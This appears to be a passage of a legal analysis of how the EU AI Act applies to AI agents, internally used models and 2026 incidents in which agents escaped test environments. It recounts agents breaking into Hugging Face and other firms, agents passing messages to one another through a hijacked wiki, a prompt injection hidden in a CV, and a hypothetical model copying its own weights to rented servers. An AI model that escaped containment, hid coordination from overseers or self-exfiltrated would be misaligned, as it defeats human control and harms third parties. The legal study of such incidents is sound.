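| Performance | Accuracy and consistency are poor measures for open-ended tasks; robustness is closer | Nobody has an answer key for the best warehouse manager |
| Misuse | The Act pays it little attention; the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models demands much more | An applicant hides instructions to the agent in a CV |
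| Privacy | The Act does not adequately protect information that an agent carries from one setting to another | The agent recalls that an applicant once complained as a customer |
| Equity | The Act is lacking on both fair decisions and fair access to the benefits of agents | The agent prefers applicants who resemble earlier recruits |
| Oversight | The duties fit poorly with systems meant to run largely without people | The refusals go out before anyone has read them |

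The performance problem appeared in a trial where the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office vending business. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. A later version did better in Anthropic's own offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation. These trials date from 2025 and are weak evidence of how often current agents fail. But they show that a buyer learns little about an agent from a single accuracy figure, because the agent can handle one part of a job well and another absurdly.

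A judge could help with some of these problems. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors arising from their interaction with people, and a judge could naturally apply that to a CV with hidden instructions. But no reading of the Act would change the other things Gardhouse and colleagues criticise, which include industry's influence over technical standards, the division of enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office, and the shortage of expert staff.

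Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, thinks the more basic difficulty is treating agents as products at all. Product safety law assumes that a product has a stable purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose likelihood someone can estimate. A coffee machine fits these assumptions because people can misuse it in only a few ways. A general agent can combine actions in sequences that no developer anticipated, and its actions change the situation in which harm may occur. Any statement of its purpose will be inaccurate unless it is too broad to guide a risk assessment.

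Faroldi's argument is convincing for a vendor that has to assess a general agent for everything it might do. It is less convincing for the importer, because an agent used to screen applicants has a specific purpose, and the main risks, such as discrimination, are well known. A judge can apply the high-risk rules to that use without knowing what else the agent can do. The argument becomes relevant again when the agent adds steps of its own, such as looking up applicants' families online.

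Faroldi proposes different solutions for limited and general agents. For limited agents, which work in a closed setting, regulators could measure how likely an agent is to break defined constraints, and technical standards under the present AI Act could include such a measure. General agents would need to understand legal norms and treat them as reasons for acting. The law would then place obligations on the agent itself, as it does on people, but the Act places duties on providers, deployers and other persons, and even a very bold purposive reading could not add the agent to that list.

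Hacker and Holweg do not consider reform very urgent. They considered a new category of "GPAI agent" for widely used agents on which other companies build, with duties like those for general-purpose models. They decided against it for now, partly because the main risks come from the underlying model, whose developer already has duties, and partly because EU cybersecurity and product liability laws cover some of the rest. But one of their own examples counts against this view. A coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops around the world could do enormous damage, yet it matches none of the high-risk uses listed in the Act. A court cannot add it to Annex III by appealing to the aim of safety, because the legislature chose a list and gave the Commission the power to amend it.

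## Models used only inside the company that built them

AI developers normally use a new model internally before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) finds signs of the same practice with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in May 2026 that developers' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. Some models are never released. One of these, an OpenAI research model, played the largest confirmed part in the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

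Staff can use an internal model for legal work, recruitment or building the next model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on the company's Gemini models, has made Google's data centres and chip design more efficient and has sped up the training of the models it runs on. A flaw in such a system could pass into its successors before any customer has used the system.

California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use. The EU AI Act has no such provision, and most of its duties begin when a product reaches the market or its first user. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Companies therefore need to know whether the Act covers a model they use only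 internally.

### What counts as a market event

A company places a system or model on the Union market when it first makes it available there. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying the system or model for distribution or "use on the Union market" as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Under Article 3(11), a company also puts a system into service when it first supplies it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose".

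Article 3(11) mentions only AI systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a model with other parts added, such as a user interface. Article 2(1)(a) follows the same division. The Act covers providers that place a system on the market or put it into service, but it covers providers of general-purpose models only if they place the model on the market. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk are in the rules for models.

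Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The model duties do not apply to a company's own model used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for third parties and people's rights are not affected. Models with systemic risk, however, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The recital also excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development and prototyping before release, which matters most for models under test.

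These passages matter less when the developer plans to release the model. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* advises providers to estimate the computing power for a large training run before it starts, and to notify the Commission if the total will reach the threshold for systemic risk. Some lawyers think the duties bind a developer as soon as it begins work on a model it means to release in the EU, although the authorities cannot enforce them until the release. This argument fails if the company never intends to release the model, and the outcome then depends on whether internal use itself counts as a market event.

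### Four routes for systems

Pistillo sets out four ways to bring an internal system under the AI Act and two ways to bring in a general-purpose model. Some have much more support than others.

| Route | Text | Context | Purpose | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System: own use in the Union | Clear | For | For | Strong |
| System: deployer in the Union | Clear | Neutral | For | Strong, but few duties follow |
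| System: output used in the Union | Fairly clear | Mixed | For | Moderate if staff use the output directly, otherwise weak |
| System: wide reading of "placing on the market" | Strained | Against | For | Weak |
| Model: wide reading of "placing on the market" | Strained | Mixed | For | Weak to moderate |
| Model: integration into a system | Only in a recital | Mixed | For | Moderate |

The words "for own use" are the best basis for applying the Act to AI systems used only inside the company that built them. If a developer gives its engineers in Paris a coding agent built on an unreleased model, it has supplied a system for its own first use in the Union. Requiring two parties for "supply" would leave the words "for own use" with almost no effect, so even the weak version of the effectiveness principle favours Pistillo's reading. The context also supports it, because the Act's definition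 of an AI system does not distinguish between internal and external users. According to Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices also treat in-house development and deployment in the Union as putting into service. The Act's protective purpose supports the same reading, since an unfair ranking harms a job applicant equally whether the employer bought the software or wrote it.

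The phrase "for its intended purpose" is slightly hard to apply here, because that purpose depends on the provider's own documents, which may not exist for an internal tool. Pistillo argues that if the provider meant to deploy the system internally, that is its purpose. This reading is looser than the definition, but a court is unlikely to let a company avoid the Act by writing nothing down.

The route has limited effect because most duties for AI systems apply only to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. An internal recruitment tool would be high-risk, but a coding agent that helps design the next frontier model probably would not.

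Article 2(1)(b) has the same limitation. It covers deployers established or located in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The European subsidiary of an American developer counts as a deployer if its staff use an internal agent. But deployers have even fewer duties than providers, and most of those duties also concern high-risk systems.

If the agent runs only in California, the Act may still apply. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output "is used in the Union". Pistillo gives the example of a company that sends an internal research agent's results to colleagues in Europe, who use them in their work. The wording fits this case, but the context gives weaker support for applying the Act. Recital 22 says the rule is meant to prevent circumvention and protect people in the Union, and it describes an EU company that contracts work out to a firm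 abroad, where a high-risk system performs it. A memo on training methods does not affect Europeans the way a high-risk system's work does.

Pistillo does not discuss another problem with the definitions. To be a provider, a company must place a system on the EU market or put it into service, which for a system it uses itself means using it in the Union. A company that runs its agent only in California has done neither. It still meets the definition of "deployer", which has no territorial element, but a court would have to relax the definition of "provider" to impose a provider's duties on it.

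The argument from output also weakens as the output's connection to the Union becomes less direct. If an internal agent wrote part of an app that Europeans download, its output is arguably in use in the Union, and the same would be true of much else that a large American developer makes. In *Lindqvist* the Court refused to turn a special rule on data exports into a general regime for the web, and it could object to this reading for the same reason.

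Pistillo's remaining argument about AI systems is that "placing on the market" includes internal use. The Commission's Blue Guide on product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. The EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation defines "in the course of a commercial activity" to include use in a trader's own business. On that basis, giving employees a tool for their work might count as making it available on the market.

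Pistillo doubts that this is the natural meaning of the words, and the context makes it even less likely. This reading would leave "putting into service" with almost no separate role. The legislature also wrote "in the Union" in one definition and "on the Union market" in the other, which suggests two different ideas. The deforestation regulation supports the opposite conclusion, because it shows that the legislature can mention a company's own business use when it wants to include it.

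### From the system to the model

The wide reading of "placing on the market" has somewhat better support for models. Recital 97 exempts some purely internal processes, which would hardly be necessary if internal use could never trigger the model duties. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list use for internal processes among their examples of placing on the market. Its *General FAQ* specifies processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. The guidelines and FAQ give the Commission's views, though, and a court adopting the wide reading would still have to explain how a model that no customer can obtain has reached a market.

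Pistillo finds the argument from integration more persuasive. Developers can do little with weights alone. Their staff need an interface, and a model that runs experiments needs tools, computing power and permission to use them, so in practice the model becomes part of a system. The European Commission likewise expects an AI agent to be a system because it will usually have an interface. When the company supplies the system to its staff in the EU, it puts it into service. Under Recital 97 the model then counts as placed on the market, and the duties for models apply along with any duties for the system.

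The steps about the system rest on the Act's articles, but the step from the system to the model appears only in Recital 97. That is a serious weakness because, under *Nilsson*, a preamble cannot justify departing from the provisions. Pistillo cites *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989), in which the Court held that a recital may cast light on how to interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule. Pistillo also relies on *Nilsson* to reject a broad reading of Recital 109 that might widen the exclusion for scientific research beyond the article that creates it. It is hard to justify reading Recital 109 strictly and Recital 97 generously without showing that Recital 97 only explains its article.

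A defender of Recital 97 can argue that Article 3(10) does not settle what "use on the Union market" means for a component that people use only inside something else, and that the recital answers that question. The Court did something similar in *Confédération paysanne*, where it found the word "mutagenesis" unclear and relied on a recital to limit it. However, Article 2(1)(a) covers systems that are placed on the market or put into service, but mentions only placing on the market for models. Pistillo speculates that the legislature saw no need to add putting into service for models because the recital already dealt with integration. The legislature may equally have decided that models should come under the Act only when they leave the company.

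The case for covering internal models is clearer from the purpose of the Act's rules on models than from their text. Recital 110 lists models that train other models among the possible sources of systemic risk, and such training is most likely to happen inside a developer's own laboratory. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and asks developers to report whether they have used a model to develop others. But the Act defines systemic risk partly by whether harm can spread "at scale across the value chain", which fits a model with many customers better than one used only internally.

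Pistillo also warns that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would cover an internal system with a narrow model, such as one that predicts protein structures, but not one with a far more capable general model. This is a good reason to cover the systems but a weaker reason to impose the model duties, because a court could apply the system rules to both systems and still hold that neither company had placed a model on the market.

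### The case against coverage

The AI Act borrows its vocabulary from product law, which mostly regulates what manufacturers release. Zhang Ying argues in 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) that the Act's definitions of a general-purpose model, a provider and placing on the market together mean that the model duties apply only to released models. On this view, the legislature was thinking of finished models and left a structural gap for unreleased ones. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, who favour reading the Act by its purpose, accept in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that it is uncertain whether the Act covers internal models.

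The objection has a direct answer for systems. According to the Blue Guide, a product law that uses the term "putting into service" applies beyond the moment when a manufacturer makes the product available. The legislature chose that term and added "for own use". The objection remains strong for models, because only the recital answers it.

A developer could also use Recital 97 in its defence. If the recital exempts purely internal processes, research by a company's own staff with its own model looks like the clearest example. Whether such research is "essential" to a product is debatable. A company could keep selling its current models without it, but one that depends on releasing better models every few months could not stop the research for long.

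The sentence about systemic risk is a better reply. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats the absence of systemic risk as a third condition of the exemption, so the most capable models can never benefit from it. The recital does not say this outright, but the sentence comes directly after the exemption, and the word "always" would add little if it did not limit that exemption. A developer may respond that "relevant obligations" means those that apply once a model is on the market. The developer would be right on this point, because the sentence removes an exemption but does not place a model on the market. The Commission's reading therefore helps only if integrating the model already counts as placing it on the market.

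The Act's territorial limits are harder to overcome. If a developer keeps an internal model away from its European offices, there is no own use in the Union and the model duties do not apply, however dangerous the model is. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses the term "avoision" for conduct that the Act may technically permit but that can defeat its aims. In *SCHUFA*, the Court read "decision" broadly, partly because of the risk of circumvention, but that word was undefined, whereas "in the Union" has a fairly plain meaning. *F.O.* is the closer comparison. In that case, the Court would not let France punish an offence committed in Germany merely because doing so would benefit road safety.

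The Act's provisions on scope depend on where companies supply or use a system and where people use its output, not on where it causes harm. However, the purpose clause refers to protection against the harmful effects of AI systems in the Union, and an agent running in California can damage a computer in Lyon. Bastians and Herbosch would like providers to report incidents if an internal model has a substantial impact within the EU, but they doubt that the Act supports this without a market event. Their doubt is justified, although the damage in Lyon could count as a use of output in the Union if someone had deliberately directed the agent there.

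### What a court would have to hold, and the effect on smaller firms

To apply the Act's model duties to an unreleased frontier model, a court would have to find that the company's staff use the model in the EU as part of a system, and that giving them access counts as supply for own use. It could base both findings on the Act's articles. It would also have to hold that Recital 97 can determine when a model reaches the market, and that systemic risk removes the exemption for internal processes. Finally, the company's use would have to go beyond the research and testing that the Act excludes.

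The holding on Recital 97 comes closest to the *contra legem* limit. The phrase "use on the Union market" leaves a judge some room for interpretation, and the purpose of the model rules is a good reason to use that room. The wording would still better support a judge who refused, especially if the case concerned a fine.

The finding on own use would affect many companies besides the frontier developers. A staffing agency with 30 employees that writes its own program to rank applicants would be the provider of a high-risk system. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, it would need the same documentation and conformity assessment as a software company that sells such programs. This is a heavy burden, but it follows from the legislature's wording, and the applicants need the same protection. Most firms with in-house tools would be little affected. The Commission estimated when preparing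 its proposal that 85% of AI systems would have no duties under the Act, but that was before the spread of chatbots and agents.

Few small firms train a general-purpose model from scratch, and those that adapt someone else's rarely become model providers. The exemption in Recital 97 covers many of the rest, but not all. For example, a translation agency might train its own general-purpose language model, which its staff use to draft every text they deliver. Clients never use the model, but the drafting process is essential to the agency's service. If a court accepted the argument from integration, the agency would have the basic duties of a model provider.

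A court that adopted the wide reading of "placing on the market" would go further, because any business use of an in-house model could then count as placing it on the market, even if the model isn't part of a system. Smaller firms could then rely only on the exemption in the recital. A court concerned about them could base its decision on integration and systemic risk together, because a training run large enough for the Act to presume systemic risk costs tens of millions of euros. That would leave the translation agency's case open.

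## Models that escaped testing in 2026 and the question of self-exfiltration

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that AI agents had escaped from testing, meaning that the agents had entered other organisations' computers from test environments meant to contain them. The AI Act excludes most testing before release, so the Commission has to decide whether that exclusion still protects a developer whose test has caused damage elsewhere. None of the three companies reported self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to a place its developer does not control. If that happened before a release, the same provisions would apply.

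### What the agents did

The best-documented case began with an internal evaluation of how well OpenAI's models could hack. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed a significant breach and said an autonomous agent had carried out the whole attack. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW, the models had sought open internet access "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

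Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test after treating them as part of the exercise.

Two more OpenAI cases came to light in September. In May, agents had used RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. The organisation that runs it stopped new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the agents had only been gathering public information and doing other harmless tasks. The independent researchers who uncovered the case said the agents had also tried to exploit a security flaw, but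 OpenAI could not confirm the attempt. In the other case, agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring, writing about 18,000 posts and using the wiki to pass messages to one another.

### The Commission's response so far

OpenAI and Anthropic told EU officials about their cases, as JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reported in August.

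| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The AI Office can enforce the rules for general-purpose models |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed an incident report on the German wiki |
| 18 September | Euractiv publishes the Commission's confirmation that OpenAI has filed no formal report on RubyGems |
| By 21 September | The Commission has sent its first formal requests for information to providers |
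| 14 October | Euronews reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have received requests about the escapes |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings against both companies |
| 6 December | The Next Web reports that the Commission is still assessing their replies |

Reports conflict on whether OpenAI notified the EU about the hijacked German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed the filing but would not say when it had arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. According to Euractiv, the company did report the Hugging Face breach.

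Virkkunen, the technology Commissioner, described the first requests on 9 October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered, among other things, whether those models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The office also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU.

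Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information". It has not found that either company broke the law.

### Two exclusions and an exception

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models, along with their output, if a company built them and put them into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before a company places them on the market or puts them into service, though such activity must still comply with other EU law. The Article 2(8) exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions".

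Recital 25 of the EU AI Act explains that the legislature wanted to support innovation, respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research. It distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research and testing, which the Act exempts only until the product reaches the market or its first user.

Because of that distinction, Article 2(6) is a poor defence for most commercial tests. A company that measures the hacking skills of a model it plans to sell is testing a product. OpenAI has a better argument for the model it never released, if it used that model only for research. But research that helps a company build its next commercial model is hardly done solely for science, and the Court of Justice reads exemptions strictly, as it did with gene editing. Article 2(8) is therefore the more relevant exemption.

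The escapes seem to fall outside the exception for real-world testing, even though they involved Hugging Face and, in the Google case, other real companies. Article 3(57) of the Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment", to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. This describes a planned trial, and a developer whose agent breaks out of a simulation has not planned one. Under Article 60, a provider that tests a high-risk system in real-world conditions also needs a testing plan, an authority's approval and, normally, the informed consent of the people involved.

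The purpose of the exception favours a wider reading, since strangers need at least as much protection from an accident as from a planned trial. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, by Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, examines the research exemptions from the point of view of medicine. According to a summary of the paper, ambiguity about real-world testing creates potential loopholes. But a court would have to disregard most of a statutory definition to bring an escape within the exception. Doing so would only remove an exclusion, and the court would still have to find a duty that applied to the developer.

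### Whether an escape ends the exclusion

The Commission has based its case on the effects of the escape. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) quotes an official who told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach also affected customers in the EU.

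Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He considers it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped during development.

Article 2(8) supports the Commission's reading more than this suggests. It excludes an "activity", and a court could hold that the break-in at Hugging Face was not part of OpenAI's testing activity, although the test caused it. The neighbouring exclusion in Article 2(6) supports this reading because it covers research models "including their output", while Article 2(8) does not mention output. Recital 25 also supports it, because a developer doesn't need freedom to intrude on strangers' computers to do research.

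A developer can answer that a test and its accidents are hard to separate, and that the legislature already provided for accidents by keeping other EU law in force. Data protection and cybersecurity rules apply during testing, and a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach. The gap in protection is therefore smaller than in *SCHUFA*. But none of those laws requires a developer to assess, before a test begins, what its model might do.

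The Commission's harder problem is that ending the exclusion does not bring the model under the Act. Article 2(1) covers providers of general-purpose models only if they place a model on the EU market. An escaped agent may affect that market without anyone having supplied it there. The official's phrase resembles the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to "a significant impact on the Union market". That definition describes the danger a model must pose before the stricter duties apply, but a company must still have placed the model on the market.

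In *Intel* (2017), an EU competition case, the Court accepted that the Commission may act against conduct outside the EU if it will foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects inside. The treaty articles behind that judgment concern competition within the internal market, so effects there are a natural test. The AI Act's scope depends instead on supply and use. A court could apply this test to the AI Act only by adding a new ground to Article 2(1), and the virus analogy does not provide one.

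In the Hugging Face case, the Commission may not need the analogy. Digital SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe. Article 2(8) excludes only testing done before a market release. If Sol was already on the EU market when the test ran, the exclusion did not cover OpenAI's testing of it, and OpenAI had the full duties of a provider for that model. OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model did most of the damage. That would affect how much of the incident the Commission could attribute to Sol, but Sol would still fall under the Act.

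Bastians and Herbosch likewise conclude in their analysis of incident reporting that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A developer that tests only unreleased models has a much stronger defence.

### Duties from the pre-training run onwards

The Commission also told Tech Policy Press that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies across a model's whole lifecycle, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, and it happens months before any release. If the Commission is right, a developer has these duties during testing whether or not the model escapes.

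This appears to conflict with the official's promise not to enforce during testing. The two statements are compatible if duties begin early but the Commission waits for an escape or a release before enforcing them, though each statement still needs its own legal basis.

The best basis for the lifecycle claim is Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks arising from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. The legislature listed development as a source of risk separate from market release. Recital 115 also says that a provider should report a serious incident caused by a model's "development or use". A provider must also notify the Commission once it knows that a training run will reach the threshold for systemic risk, which it can know before training ends.

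Two articles of the EU AI Act count against this. Article 2(8) expressly excludes development before release. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model to exclude models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Under that definition, Article 55 does not yet cover a model that is still being tested.

The word "development" also keeps a meaning on the narrow reading, because developers go on training models after release and a flaw introduced during early training can harm users years later. The weak version of the effectiveness principle therefore gives the Commission little help, since the word is not redundant without the Commission's reading.

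A middle position reconciles these provisions better than either side's position. A company that never releases a model owes no Article 55 duties for it. Once the company releases the model, it must be able to show that it assessed the risks from the model's development, including the risk of an escape during testing. Recital 114 supports this position, because under it providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". A provider that starts its assessment on the day of release has not done this.

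On this view, the Commission could examine the test in which Anthropic's model reached three organisations if Anthropic released that model in the EU, whether before or after the test. Stanciuc's account of the planned proceedings suggests a similar theory. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. This argument is more promising than the virus analogy because it rests on a duty in the Act and does not require the Commission to treat a break-in as a sale.

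The law is harder to apply in this way to OpenAI's research model because the company never released it. But the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models treat whatever a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after release. If the research model and a product already on sale in Europe came from the same run, the Commission could say that the model was on the market all along. The guidelines do not bind courts, and a judge might doubt that two networks with very different abilities are one model. Still, developers often build several products from one expensive run, so whether two models share a run could decide a case.

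Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, doubts that anyone can yet be sure whether the AI Office can use its powers on unreleased models. Gori told Soares that doing so raises "complex interpretive questions", because the Act is product legislation centred on market release and putting into service. Gori is right about the Act's structure, which favours the developers. The middle position is consistent with that structure, because nothing in Article 55 becomes enforceable until a product exists.

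### What the drafters had foreseen

Scannell also argues that the law "never envisaged the problems we are now seeing with rogue agent escapes". The Act's preamble partly contradicts this. Recital 110 lists risks that international work on AI had identified by 2024, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", offensive cyber capabilities and models "making copies of themselves". It adds that systemic risks increase with a model's autonomy and access to tools, and can arise at any stage of the model's lifecycle.

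The drafters therefore knew that a model might act against its developer's wishes, attack computers or replicate, so Scannell is mostly wrong about the risk. Scannell is right about the setting, though, because the drafters do not seem to have imagined this happening during a safety test. The recital does not mention such an accident, and Article 2(8) reads as though testing before release were a private matter, with real-world trials as the only exception.

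The escapes differ from the older cases on new technology because the legislature of 2024 knew about uncontrolled AI. In *Lindqvist*, the drafters lacked similar knowledge of the web, so the Court could not presume that they had meant "transfer" to cover web pages. The legislature's knowledge helps the Commission show the purpose of the rules on systemic risk. It also helps the developers, because a legislature that names self-replicating models in one paragraph and excludes testing in another may have meant both. Courts can more easily read silence as a choice when the drafters knew about the subject, as with the email addresses in *Constantin Film Verleih*.

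The legislature amended the Act in July 2026 and left Articles 2(6) and 2(8) unchanged. A developer could not plausibly present this as approval of the exclusions after the first escapes, because Parliament and the Council signed Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 8 July, eight days before Hugging Face disclosed its breach, and the public learned about RubyGems only in September. The legislature could, however, have used the amendment to settle an older uncertainty about duties in the development phase, but did not. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) had listed those duties among the Act's doubtful points in April 2025.

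Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for the Parliament, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs. Courts give little weight to what a negotiator says after a law is adopted, and Benifei's statement doesn't fully support the Commission, because he describes the power to restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which is the condition in dispute.

### Which escapes were serious incidents

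Article 55(1)(c) requires a provider to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
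- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition refers to AI systems, while Article 55 refers to models. A court would have little difficulty reconciling the two, because otherwise model providers would have nothing to report, and an agent is a system anyway.

The Hugging Face breach is the strongest candidate for a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act. The agents compromised part of a company's infrastructure, which a court could treat as serious harm to property, although the Act does not say whether "property" includes data and working computers. If the agents reached personal data, the breach of data protection duties would be a firmer basis. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and the definition's item on fundamental rights, unlike the others, does not require the result to be serious. Under either item, the released model need only have contributed to the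 result, because the definition includes indirect causes.

It is less clear whether the Act required OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident. Euractiv and Soares both say it did, but the Commission confirmed only that OpenAI had not filed a report. Many programmers depend on the registry, yet a four-day stop on new accounts is not irreversible. Removing 500 files took the operator time, which may or may not amount to serious harm. Euractiv itself notes that the law is not quite clear about how severe an incident must be, and infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report fairly narrowly.

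The wiki hardly fits the definition. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, checks for the four results and finds none. Nobody died, infrastructure kept running and no published account identifies a violated right. Hennis suggests that OpenAI had good reasons to file anyway. It had just promised to disclose more, and under the voluntary code of practice, which it signed in 2025, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

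The wiki incident was still a warning, because agents had coordinated with one another for two months and outside researchers noticed before any monitoring system did. A purposive reading might count such an event as serious, since the duty to report exists so that regulators can act before a worse one happens. The drafting history weighs against this reading. The Commission's 2021 proposal counted an incident as serious if it led, "might have led or might lead" to one of the listed results, but the legislature removed the quoted words. A court that put them back would be overruling the legislature's choice, much as in *Constantin Film Verleih*.

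The code partly fills the gap. Hennis found that it refers three times to "near misses", a term the Act does not use. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify systemic risks, and must reassess their safety framework if such events suggest the risks are no longer acceptable. The code also lists public forums among the places a provider may monitor for signs of trouble, and a wiki full of posts by agents would have been such a sign.

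### A model that copies itself before release

Suppose a developer in California, which already sells other models in the EU, plans to release a more capable one in June. During a test in April, the model copies its weights to rented servers in Frankfurt, where the copy takes on small online jobs to pay the rent. The developer discovers the copying on the second day, and the hosting company deletes the copy on the ninth. Nobody suffers measurable harm.

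According to the companies, the agents in the 2026 escapes acted on outside systems, but no copy of a model left the companies' own machines. A developer can end such an incident by switching those machines off. It cannot do that in the Frankfurt case, because a working copy of the model is running on someone else's machines. The Frankfurt case looks much more like a product leaving the factory, so it is a better test of whether a model can reach the market without its maker's consent.

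The developer almost certainly did not place the model on the market, because it did not supply the model to anyone. According to the Commission's Blue Guide, placing a product on the market requires an offer or agreement between at least two persons to transfer ownership, possession or another right in it. The hosting company agreed to rent out servers, and the developer offered nothing. The developer also did not put a system into service, because it neither supplied the copy for anyone's use nor used it in Germany.

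A court could stretch "supply" to cover an involuntary loss, reasoning that people in the EU face the same danger whether a developer releases a model or loses control of it. But then a developer whose model was stolen would also have placed it on the market, and would have to provide technical documentation to companies that build products on the stolen copy. The Court rejected a reading with similarly strange results in *Lindqvist*. The position would change if the developer found the escaped copy and let it keep working for the income, because the developer would then come close to using the system in the Union for its own purposes.

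Product liability law has dealt with goods that left their maker's control. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which Gori mentions, covers software and applies to products released after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Gori asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say "I didn't want this to happen", or whether somebody must examine what the company did to prevent it.

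In *Veedfald* (2001), the Court interpreted the equivalent defence in the previous directive. A Danish hospital had ruined a donor kidney by flushing it with a defective fluid made at another hospital with the same owner. The owner argued that the fluid had never left its control and so had never entered circulation. The Court read the defence strictly and rejected that argument, because the hospital had used the fluid on a patient as intended. But it accepted that the defence covers products that someone other than the producer removed from the manufacturing process, and products used against the producer's intention, for example before they were finished.

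The Frankfurt copy fits that description well, because the model was unfinished and its developer did not want it to leave. The comparison therefore supports the conclusion that there was no market release. It does not settle whether the developer took proper care, because the defence concerns only how the product got out. Article 55's duties to mitigate risks and provide adequate security, by contrast, concern what the developer did beforehand, so a developer bound by them could not answer simply that it had not wanted the model to leave.

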